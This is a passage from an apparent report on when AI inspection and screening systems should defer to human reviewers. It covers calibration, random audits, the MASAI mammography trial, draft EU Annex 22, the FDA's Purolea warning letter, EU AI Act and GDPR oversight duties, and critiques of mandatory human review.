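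*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and deferrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which can partly compensate if the model is overconfident about one type of item and not another.

Calibration is hardest to check near the threshold, where it matters most. A factory that inspects 1,000 items scored near a 0.5% threshold should expect about five defects. If it finds exactly five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.16% to 1.2%, so the factory needs several thousand checks to set the threshold well.

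Scores can also drift out of calibration while the model remains good at ranking cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's AI at 12 British screening sites, where it did not affect patients' care. The researchers had set its threshold with images from 2016. On new images from 2023, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 6.5% in their earlier study of old images. The first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

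The AI ranked cases as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new images, so the researchers could fix much of the problem by moving the threshold. They did so after about two weeks, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In a live system, reviewers would have had nearly twice as many flagged cases as planned during those two weeks, so bad calibration can overload a review queue.

### Why confidence fails on unfamiliar defects

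A score that is well calibrated on ordinary production can still be badly wrong about something new. A classifier's confidence usually rises with distance from its learned boundary between good and defective examples. If a new kind of contamination falls far on the "good" side of that boundary, the system passes it with high confidence, and sending a wider range of doubtful scores to a person won't catch it.

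*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to defer a decision. The model makes an ambiguity rejection when it can't reliably tell the answer for that kind of case, and a novelty rejection when the case is too different from its training examples.

More training data doesn't always resolve ambiguous cases. The picture may lack the feature that separates good items from defective ones, or the model may be too simple to represent the difference. If the picture lacks the feature, the item should go to someone who can examine it directly or look up the missing fact.

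Novelty can also come from broken sensors, gradual changes in production, and inputs designed to fool the system. A separate novelty filter can compare each item with the training data before the main model sees it. This works with any model, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter can't use what is known about the model's mistakes. A rule based on the model's confidence can, but its reliability depends on the confidence measure. A factory therefore needs both the filter and the rule. The anomaly detectors described earlier can serve as the filter, although they often overlook missing parts.

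### Other reasons to call a person

Some triggers for review don't come from the image at all.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score between the two thresholds | A faint scratch | Confident mistakes |
| Novelty | An unknown kind of contamination | Defects that resemble normal items |
| New product, supplier or equipment | The first batches from a new oven | Changes that nobody reported |
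| Severity | A part that holds an aircraft seat | Harm that nobody foresaw |
| Disagreement between models | One passes an item, another fails it | Mistakes they share |

Even seemingly minor changes in equipment should trigger human review. In the British study, Google's AI flagged 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those whose images came from an older model by the same manufacturer. *Production-Ready End-to-End Visual Quality Inspection for Defect Detection on Surfaces* (Trampert, Masiak and colleagues, 2024) warns that replacing a conventional oven with an induction oven can change the pattern of defects so much that an inspection system needs recalibrating. A simple precaution is to have a person review every item after such a change until there are enough results to check the AI's scores.

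A more severe defect does not always call for human review. If an escape in the worked example costs 50,000 instead of 500, review is worthwhile only when the probability of a defect is between 0.005% and 0.18%. Above 0.18%, the factory should reject the item automatically, because a reviewer who misses a fifth of defects is too unreliable to clear it. A dangerous defect is a good reason to look for a better test or a second independent reviewer.

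Disagreement between models is useful evidence that at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since models often make the same mistakes. Agreement between repeated answers from one model has the same weakness. Saketos and colleagues use this agreement to measure confidence, but caution that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Disagreements also create work. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second of two human readers with the AI and sending disagreements to a further review. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, but further reviews rose by 60%, from 7,740 to 12,408. Total reading time still fell by about a third.

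A factory can keep these triggers separate, rather than combining them into one risk score, and record how often each one leads to a justified change of verdict. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a risk score with hand-chosen weights did worse than the alternatives at every review rate shown. Oppermann and colleagues suggest using past disagreements between people and the AI to improve later estimates of the AI's uncertainty.

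### Random checks of passed items

All these triggers can fail on the same item, such as a familiar-looking defect with a confident score. The only way to find out how often this happens is to inspect a random sample of the items that passed automatically.

Suppose inspectors check 3,000 of the items and find no defects. If the true share of defective items were *q*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *q* ≈ 0.1%, which is the 95% upper limit. When inspectors find no defects, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of items checked.

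| Items checked | Defects found | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.010% |

For a factory that passes a million items a year, a limit of 0.1% still allows for up to 1,000 escapes. The limit is also an average across all output. A product variant that makes up 5% of output would supply only about 150 of the 3,000 checks, so its own upper limit would be 2%.

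The calculation assumes that inspectors catch every defect in the items they check. If they miss 20%, the limit rises to about 0.125%. The factory can measure the miss rate by planting known defects among the items. Inspectors who wrongly reject 5% of good items would raise about 150 false alarms in 3,000 checks, so the factory needs a more reliable test to confirm each reported defect.

A computer should choose the sample at random. The spot checks in Oppermann and colleagues' design, where people choose results that interest them, may find problems but can't be used for this calculation. The result also applies only to the period sampled, so the count has to start again after a change of supplier. A smaller random sample of rejected items would show how many good items the system scraps.

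### Using reviewed cases for retraining

Each reviewed case gives the factory a new labelled example. Trampert and colleagues describe how the car-parts maker ZF uses such labels to train a system that inspects clutch springs for commercial vehicles. When the system is new, operators classify every spring. They mark the suspicious area of the image, the system cuts that area into small patches, and the operators label each patch as good or defective. After training on these labels, the system refers a spring to an operator only when its confidence is low or new features appear. Trampert and colleagues report that the system cut the "false-error rate" from 16.83% under the old image-processing software to 2.80%, and that it replaced that software in production.

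However, reviewed cases are not a fair sample of production. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 items, of which 1% are defective.

| What the system did | Items | Truly defective |
|---|---|---|
| Passed automatically | 9,000 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Sent to a reviewer | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Rejected automatically | 100 | 37 (37%) |

A model trained only on the reviewed items would learn from data in which defects are five times as common as in production, and its scores would probably be too high. If the factory adds the 9,000 passed items and labels them all "good", the 18 defective items among them become training examples of good items, and the next model is more likely to pass similar defects.

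Reviewers' mistakes also get into the labels. The reviewer from the worked example would correctly label 36 of the 45 defective items as defective, but also about 43 of the 855 good ones. More than half of the items labeled defective in the new training data would therefore be good. Checking the items labeled defective a second time would remove most of these errors and take far less work than repeating all 900 reviews.

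Deferring only some cases can also prevent a system from detecting its own mistakes. Saketos and colleagues consider a system that learns whether the AI was right only when it defers a case. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time at a certain level of confidence. There is a 59% chance that it is right on all of the first five cases reviewed at that level. If the system then estimated the AI's accuracy at 100%, it would stop deferring such cases and never get the evidence that would correct the estimate.

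Their remedy is to act on a deliberately pessimistic estimate. If all *N* reviewed cases at a given level were correct, the estimate is

e^(−φ/*N*), with φ = ln *T* + ln ln *T*,

where *T* is the total number of cases the system expects to handle. For 50,000 cases, the estimate is only 7% after five correct answers, 88% after 100 and 98.7% after 1,000. The system therefore keeps deferring until it has good evidence that it can stop.

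Random checks are another remedy because they supply labels for cases the system passed. If inspectors check 300 of the 9,000 passed items, each should count 30 times in any estimate of the overall defect rate. But those 300 items would contain fewer than one defect on average, while 300 of the uncertain items would contain 15. Uncertain cases are therefore better for finding defects, and random ones for measuring performance. It makes sense to keep some of the random cases out of training and use them to test each new version of the model.

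### The MASAI trial

The largest good test of routing by risk comes from breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI, the standard practice there. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara helped decide how many radiologists would read them.

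Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists saw after first reading the images without the marks.
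4. Radiologists made the final decision about whether to recall a woman for more tests. They had instructions to recall those in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. If the AI could not produce a score, the examination got the standard reading.

Radiologists saw the risk score for every examination. The researchers wanted the score to make them more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. This is the change of threshold described in the previous section, applied where it should help most.

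The scores separated the women well. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except for 306 without a score.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

About 7% of the women had a score of 10, and they had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists knew the scores, though, so that share may be high partly because they looked harder at women with high scores.

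*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, on cancers that appeared between screenings.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
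|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (detection rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 29% more cancers per woman. The number of false alarms hardly differed (772 compared with 765).

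The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the closest thing in this trial to escapes. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit, an 18% increase, just met that test. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be chance, although the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* refers to fewer missed cancers.

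The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). It came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Twenty-three of the 76 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Finding more defects at inspection therefore doesn't guarantee an equal fall in later failures.

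MASAI is strong evidence that AI can safely remove much of the second reading. But it compared a hybrid arrangement with two human readers and had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on what the AI would have done alone. It also can't separate the benefit of routing from that of the marks on the images. All the reading took place at one centre, with mostly experienced radiologists and one AI system.

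The trial also doesn't show that every examination needs a human reader. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 readings. That is about 100 hours of work for each cancer, at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial with 31,301 women in which AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its help. For comparison, each woman's images also went through standard reading by two radiologists. The AI procedure cut radiologists' workload by 64% and found 15% more cancers, but it also recalled 15% more women, which was too large an increase to meet the trial's standard.

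ScreenTrustCAD, another screening trial, measured how AI performed alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), while one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). Adding the radiologist may therefore have helped find a few more cancers, but a hospital would have to weigh this small gain against the radiologist's time and any difference in false alarms.

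## What do the rules require?

Neither the EU nor the US has a general rule that a person must check every product an AI inspects. The requirements depend on the industry and on whether the decision is about a product or a person. In medicine manufacturing, draft European rules would let a thoroughly tested model accept or reject products by itself, while US rules make a drug maker's quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting products. European laws on online platforms and personal data require human involvement in some decisions that affect people. Critics argue that reviewers often can't catch the errors these laws rely on them to catch.

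### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

Drug makers must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines and documenting the work. Inspectors judge factories against the EU's GMP guide, which has annexes on particular topics. In July 2025 European regulators published a draft annex on AI. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* gives the aims as supporting innovation and harmonising regulation.

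The official text, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers machine learning models in "critical" applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they don't learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output).

| Type of model | Example | Position in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic | A fixed model that always gives the same photograph of a vial the same score | Acceptable for critical uses after testing |
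| Dynamic | A model that keeps learning from inspectors' verdicts | Not for critical uses |
| Probabilistic | A model that may pass a vial once and fail it the next time from the same photograph | Not for critical uses |
| Generative AI, including large language models | A chatbot that drafts training material | Non-critical uses only, with a qualified person responsible for the output |

The label "probabilistic" is confusing here. A model that gives a vial a 7% chance of being cracked is deterministic if it gives 7% every time for the same input, so calibrated scores are acceptable. Companies can retrain a static model, but they must document the change and either test the model again or justify not doing so. The same applies when the items the model inspects change, such as when vials come from a new glass supplier.

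### How a company would test a model

An expert in the manufacturing process first describes what the model is for and which inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The company divides these inputs into subgroups where relevant, for example by factory, equipment or type of defect. Before acceptance testing starts, the expert sets the standard the model must reach.

That standard must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces, so a company has to measure how well its current inspectors do. This is useful because many comparisons of AI with people rely on general figures for human inspection. But the standard can still be low. If inspectors miss a fifth of cracked vials, a model that misses a fifth would pass, unless the company chooses a stricter standard.

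The test data must cover every subgroup, with enough examples of each to give adequate statistical confidence. The draft sets no minimum number, but the calculation used earlier for random checks of passed items indicates the scale. To be 95% confident that its model catches at least 95% of each type of defect, a company needs 59 examples of each type, and the model must catch all of them (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). For eight types of defect, that is 472 defective vials. To show a detection rate of 99%, the company would need 299 of each type, or 2,392 in total.

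Such numbers are hard to reach when defects are rare, and the draft advises against filling the gap with generated test data, such as images made by generative AI. It also requires the labels to be very accurate, which may mean having several experts check them independently or confirming them in a laboratory.

People who develop the model must not have had access to the test data. If a company can't keep those roles apart, a developer who might have seen the data has to work in a pair with a colleague who hasn't. The company must also record how many times it has used each set of test data, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test may end up with one that works only on those vials.

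During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision, using heatmaps or similar tools where they apply. Someone must review these features before the company approves the results. Müller found heatmaps most useful for this kind of task.

The system should also log a confidence score for each test result where possible. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" instead of a verdict. This is a simple form of deferral, with the usual weakness that a model can give a wrong verdict with high confidence when a type of defect was missing from its training data. The draft partly addresses this weakness by requiring regular checks on whether inputs still resemble those the company planned for.

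### What the draft asks of reviewers

Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly if a human operator makes the final decision with the model's help. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of the model's use, monitor the operator's training and consistency as in any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. An operator may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

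Human review therefore replaces some of the testing, and the company has to show that the review works. The draft doesn't specify how to monitor an operator. One way would be to plant defective items for the operator to catch, provided the company also counts how often the operator rejects good items.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, argues in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* that monitoring people is harder than testing software, because most teams have far less practice at it. He describes a client whose AI tool classified the risk of deviations from approved procedures. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable.

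A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low risk, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It looked for words from its training data, such as "sterile", and gave low scores when it didn't find them. The client now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not in its training data.

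A hypothetical example shows why the pattern was visible only in the totals. Suppose 20% of deviations at a company's other sites are high risk, and one site has 40 deviations with none rated high. If the site were like the others, the chance of this would be 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500. A reviewer couldn't see this from any single classification. The site might really be safer, so the figure justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an error. Bhandari's case is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it is a good argument for requiring companies to monitor results by site as well as review individual outputs.

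### The objections to excluding generative AI

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes from EMA (2026). The exclusion of generative AI was one of the main points of dispute. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked regulators to allow dynamic, probabilistic and generative models in critical applications if companies evaluate them rigorously and keep them under control. It argued that limiting the annex to static models would restrict innovation.

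Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports an update that EMA's Brendan Cuddy gave at an ISPE conference in April. Regulators had finished reviewing the comments by then. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical a use is and what controls surround it, and not to ban particular technologies.

The draft gives no reason for the exclusion, but an obvious concern is that a language model's output can vary. If a model notices a missing signature in a batch record nine times out of ten, a single test on that record would probably make it look reliable. A company could still measure the failure rate by running each test record many times, though this takes more testing. Open-ended text is a more serious difficulty because a drafted procedure may contain ten correct steps and omit a critical one, whereas a verdict of "accept" is either right or wrong.

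EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, experts presented evidence in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second. EMA asked whether "guardrails" (controls that prevent, detect or contain bad outputs) could make generative AI acceptable. It also asked what human oversight would still be necessary with guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. It requested evidence that guardrails work, such as stress tests and failure analyses.

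By August, PharmTech (2026) had reported that the objections had led EMA to reconsider the limits of its position. In February, EMA had expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give early 2027. Annex 22 was still a draft when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article on 4 November. Going by the June timetable, it remains a draft in December 2026, so its wording on generative AI could change.

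### The quality unit in American drug factories

Under the US federal regulation eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, every drug maker must have a quality control unit with the responsibility and authority to approve or reject drug products, ingredients, containers and labels. The unit must also approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

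Section 211.68 of the same regulations allows automatic equipment, including computers, if the company routinely checks it under a written programme, so a person does not have to look at every tablet. A camera can reject individual vials while the quality unit remains responsible for the batch. The unit's legal authority also helps protect it from pressure by a production manager who wants to ship on time.

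The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied these rules to unreviewed AI output in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April 2026. Purolea, a Michigan company that made homeopathic drugs, told inspectors it had used AI agents to create specifications, procedures and master production records in order to comply with FDA requirements. FDA wrote that a company using AI in this way must review the documents for accuracy and compliance, and that Purolea's failure to do so violated section 211.22(c).

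Inspectors also found that the company had distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that it reliably gives a good product). Purolea replied that it hadn't known the law required this because its AI agent had never mentioned it. Reading the AI's documents more carefully might not have revealed the problem, because they didn't necessarily contain any errors. The reviewer would have had to know the rule already. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people also did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot.

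Inspectors also saw insects, filth and leaves in Purolea's factory, and the company released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing the batch records. The letter therefore doesn't show how much harm the AI did. Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote. If it resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

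Global Key Solutions' *The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* identifies this as the first warning letter in which FDA's drug centre named AI as a contributing factor when it found a finished medicine "adulterated". That legal term covers drugs made in breach of manufacturing rules. James Boiani, a lawyer quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, regards the letter as traditional enforcement in a case where AI was heavily involved. That seems right, since FDA relied on existing regulations that don't mention AI.

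FDA is more permissive than the European draft annex in one respect. It accepts AI as an aid in writing specifications and production records if a qualified person clears the result. The draft annex would exclude generative AI from critical uses even if a person reviews the output, and a specification that determines whether a medicine is safe would probably count as critical.

### How much review is enough?

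FDA's phrase "any output" does not specify how closely the quality unit must review each output. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) considers a standard under which companies would review less as they showed a tool to be more reliable. It warns that without clear guidance, quality staff have little reason to check less, because FDA could hold them responsible for violations.

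Reviewing only the riskier documents could take much less time than reviewing all of them. Suppose an AI tool checks 2,000 documents a month and makes a serious error in two of them. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each document and catches 80% of errors would find 1.6 errors a month in 333 hours, or about one per 208 hours. If the company could identify a riskier fifth of the documents that contained 80% of the errors, reviewing only those would find about 1.3 errors in 67 hours, or one per 52 hours. But this would miss more errors, and a US drug maker would still have to review every record that section 211.192 covers.

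Under the European draft, by contrast, the amount of review depends on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. A company that has tested its model thoroughly may therefore be able to do less human review, but only if the annex allows that model.

### Which inspection systems does the EU AI Act cover?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI in all industries, but its strictest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, apply only to "high-risk" systems. Most factory inspection systems probably don't qualify as high-risk.

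A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant EU product law requires an independent body to assess that product. The list of product laws covers medical devices and lifts, among other products, but not medicines. Software that reads breast scans can be high-risk because it is itself a medical device. A camera that checks finished lift doors for scratches is not high-risk under this rule because it is not a component of the lift.

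Systems can also be high-risk because of how companies use them. The Act lists uses such as credit scoring, monitoring workers' performance, and safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity. An assembly-line camera that checks hoses could therefore become high-risk if managers used it to rate the workers who fit them.

Some borderline cases remain unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk AI, and that the trade association MedTech Europe was worried about legal uncertainty for devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

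For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

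Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve every output of every high-risk system. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

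An engineer can build a stop button and an override, but it is harder to ensure that reviewers are aware of automation bias. The evidence in the earlier section on reviewers' lapses gives little reason to think a warning in a manual would be enough.

These duties don't apply yet. The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. After the 2026 amendments, the latest dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026).

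### When the decision is about a person

Online platforms have a more direct duty. Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to a platform about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Very small companies are mostly exempt.

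The Act still lets a classifier remove a post without anyone looking at it, and requires human involvement only when someone complains. The Instagram user in Brazil whose breast cancer post Facebook removed in 2020 had no such guarantee, and the Act doesn't protect users there now either. It is also unclear how much a moderator must do for it to count as "supervision". A moderator who reads each complaint would clearly meet the standard, but one who approves hundreds of suggested replies an hour might not.

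Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

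A company can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. It held that automatically producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a loan.

Article 22 doesn't apply to an AI's decision to reject a circuit board, because the decision isn't about a person. In compliance work, it normally wouldn't apply to an AI flagging an invoice for a missing number, but it could well apply to an AI closing a customer's bank account on suspicion of fraud.

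### The case for mandatory review

Supporters of these requirements cite accountability, the ability to appeal decisions, and the power to stop a system. All three can matter even when reviewers do not improve average accuracy.

If the law names a quality unit, the unit's members can't blame a supplier's software for a bad batch, as Purolea tried to do. An appeal lets the affected person supply facts that the AI never had, which is a better use of human judgement than asking a moderator to look at the same image again. A person who can stop a system can prevent many errors at once, even if they are no better than the AI at judging individual items. If a lamp fails and a camera starts passing everything on a line that makes 100 units a minute, an operator who halts the line after five minutes limits the damage to about 500 units.

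But the rules differ in what they ask the person to do, and few of them require evidence that the person can do it.

| Rule | What it covers | The person's role | Must anyone measure how well the review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Critical AI models in medicine manufacturing | Decides with the model's help if the company has tested it less | Yes, the company monitors the operator |
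| US section 211.22 | Drug products, procedures and specifications | Approves or rejects | Not under this section |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems | Can understand, override and stop the system | Article 14 sets no measure |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Complaints about platforms' decisions | Supervises the decision | Not under this article |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on people | Intervenes when the person asks | Not under this article |

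### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green of the University of Michigan's School of Information criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three common approaches: restricting decisions made solely by automation, requiring that officials keep their discretion, and requiring that human involvement be "meaningful". He argued that all three depend on people judging an algorithm's outputs well and correcting its mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't do.

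His second objection is that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who is free to override it. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, while the people who bought or built the system avoid it.

Suppose a platform's classifier wrongly removes 1,000 posts a month in a language it handles badly, and users complain about 5% of the removals. Even if the moderators decide every complaint correctly, they restore only 50 posts, and the other 950 stay down. The platform has met its duty to involve people in handling complaints, but fixing the classifier would have helped far more users.

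Green proposes instead to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes is likely to work. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Without good evidence that reviewers could catch the algorithm's errors, the agency could not use their presence to justify the system.

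### Replies and alternatives

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this diagnosis, including that lawmakers often add a person carelessly. But they argue that people in the loop can do more than correct errors. For example, they can give reasons for a decision, treat the affected person with dignity, or deliberately slow a process down. The three scholars propose deciding what the person is for and then regulating the whole system of person and machine so that the person can do that job. By this standard, a moderator who catches few errors might still be worthwhile if their job is to hear a user's side, but a vial inspector who catches few errors would not be.

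Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows safeguards from democratic government, such as having several people decide together and limiting overseers' terms. These safeguards keep individual oversight but don't depend on any one overseer being reliable. But second opinions help less when people make the same mistakes, so a company would still have to test the arrangement.

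In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer with an hourly quota may lack self-control, and one whose manager overturns every objection lacks power. These conditions are useful for spotting sham oversight, but they don't specify what share of errors an overseer must catch, so someone could meet all four and still miss a third of them.

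Green's proposal has drawbacks. If an agency needs strong evidence before it can use an algorithm, the existing human process stays in place until then, and that process may be worse. Evidence about rare disasters is hard to collect, so a strict standard could block a safe system for years. Green also wrote about government decisions, such as whether to detain someone before trial. Public approval makes sense for those, but few people would want to require it for a camera that checks bottle caps.

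A factory could adopt the first half of his proposal without the second. The draft annex already comes close, since it requires a company to define the model's job, test the model against the process it replaces, and monitor any operator whose review is used in place of testing. But it doesn't require the company to compare the model's performance with and without the operator's review. Adding that comparison would let inspectors see whether the review prevents errors.
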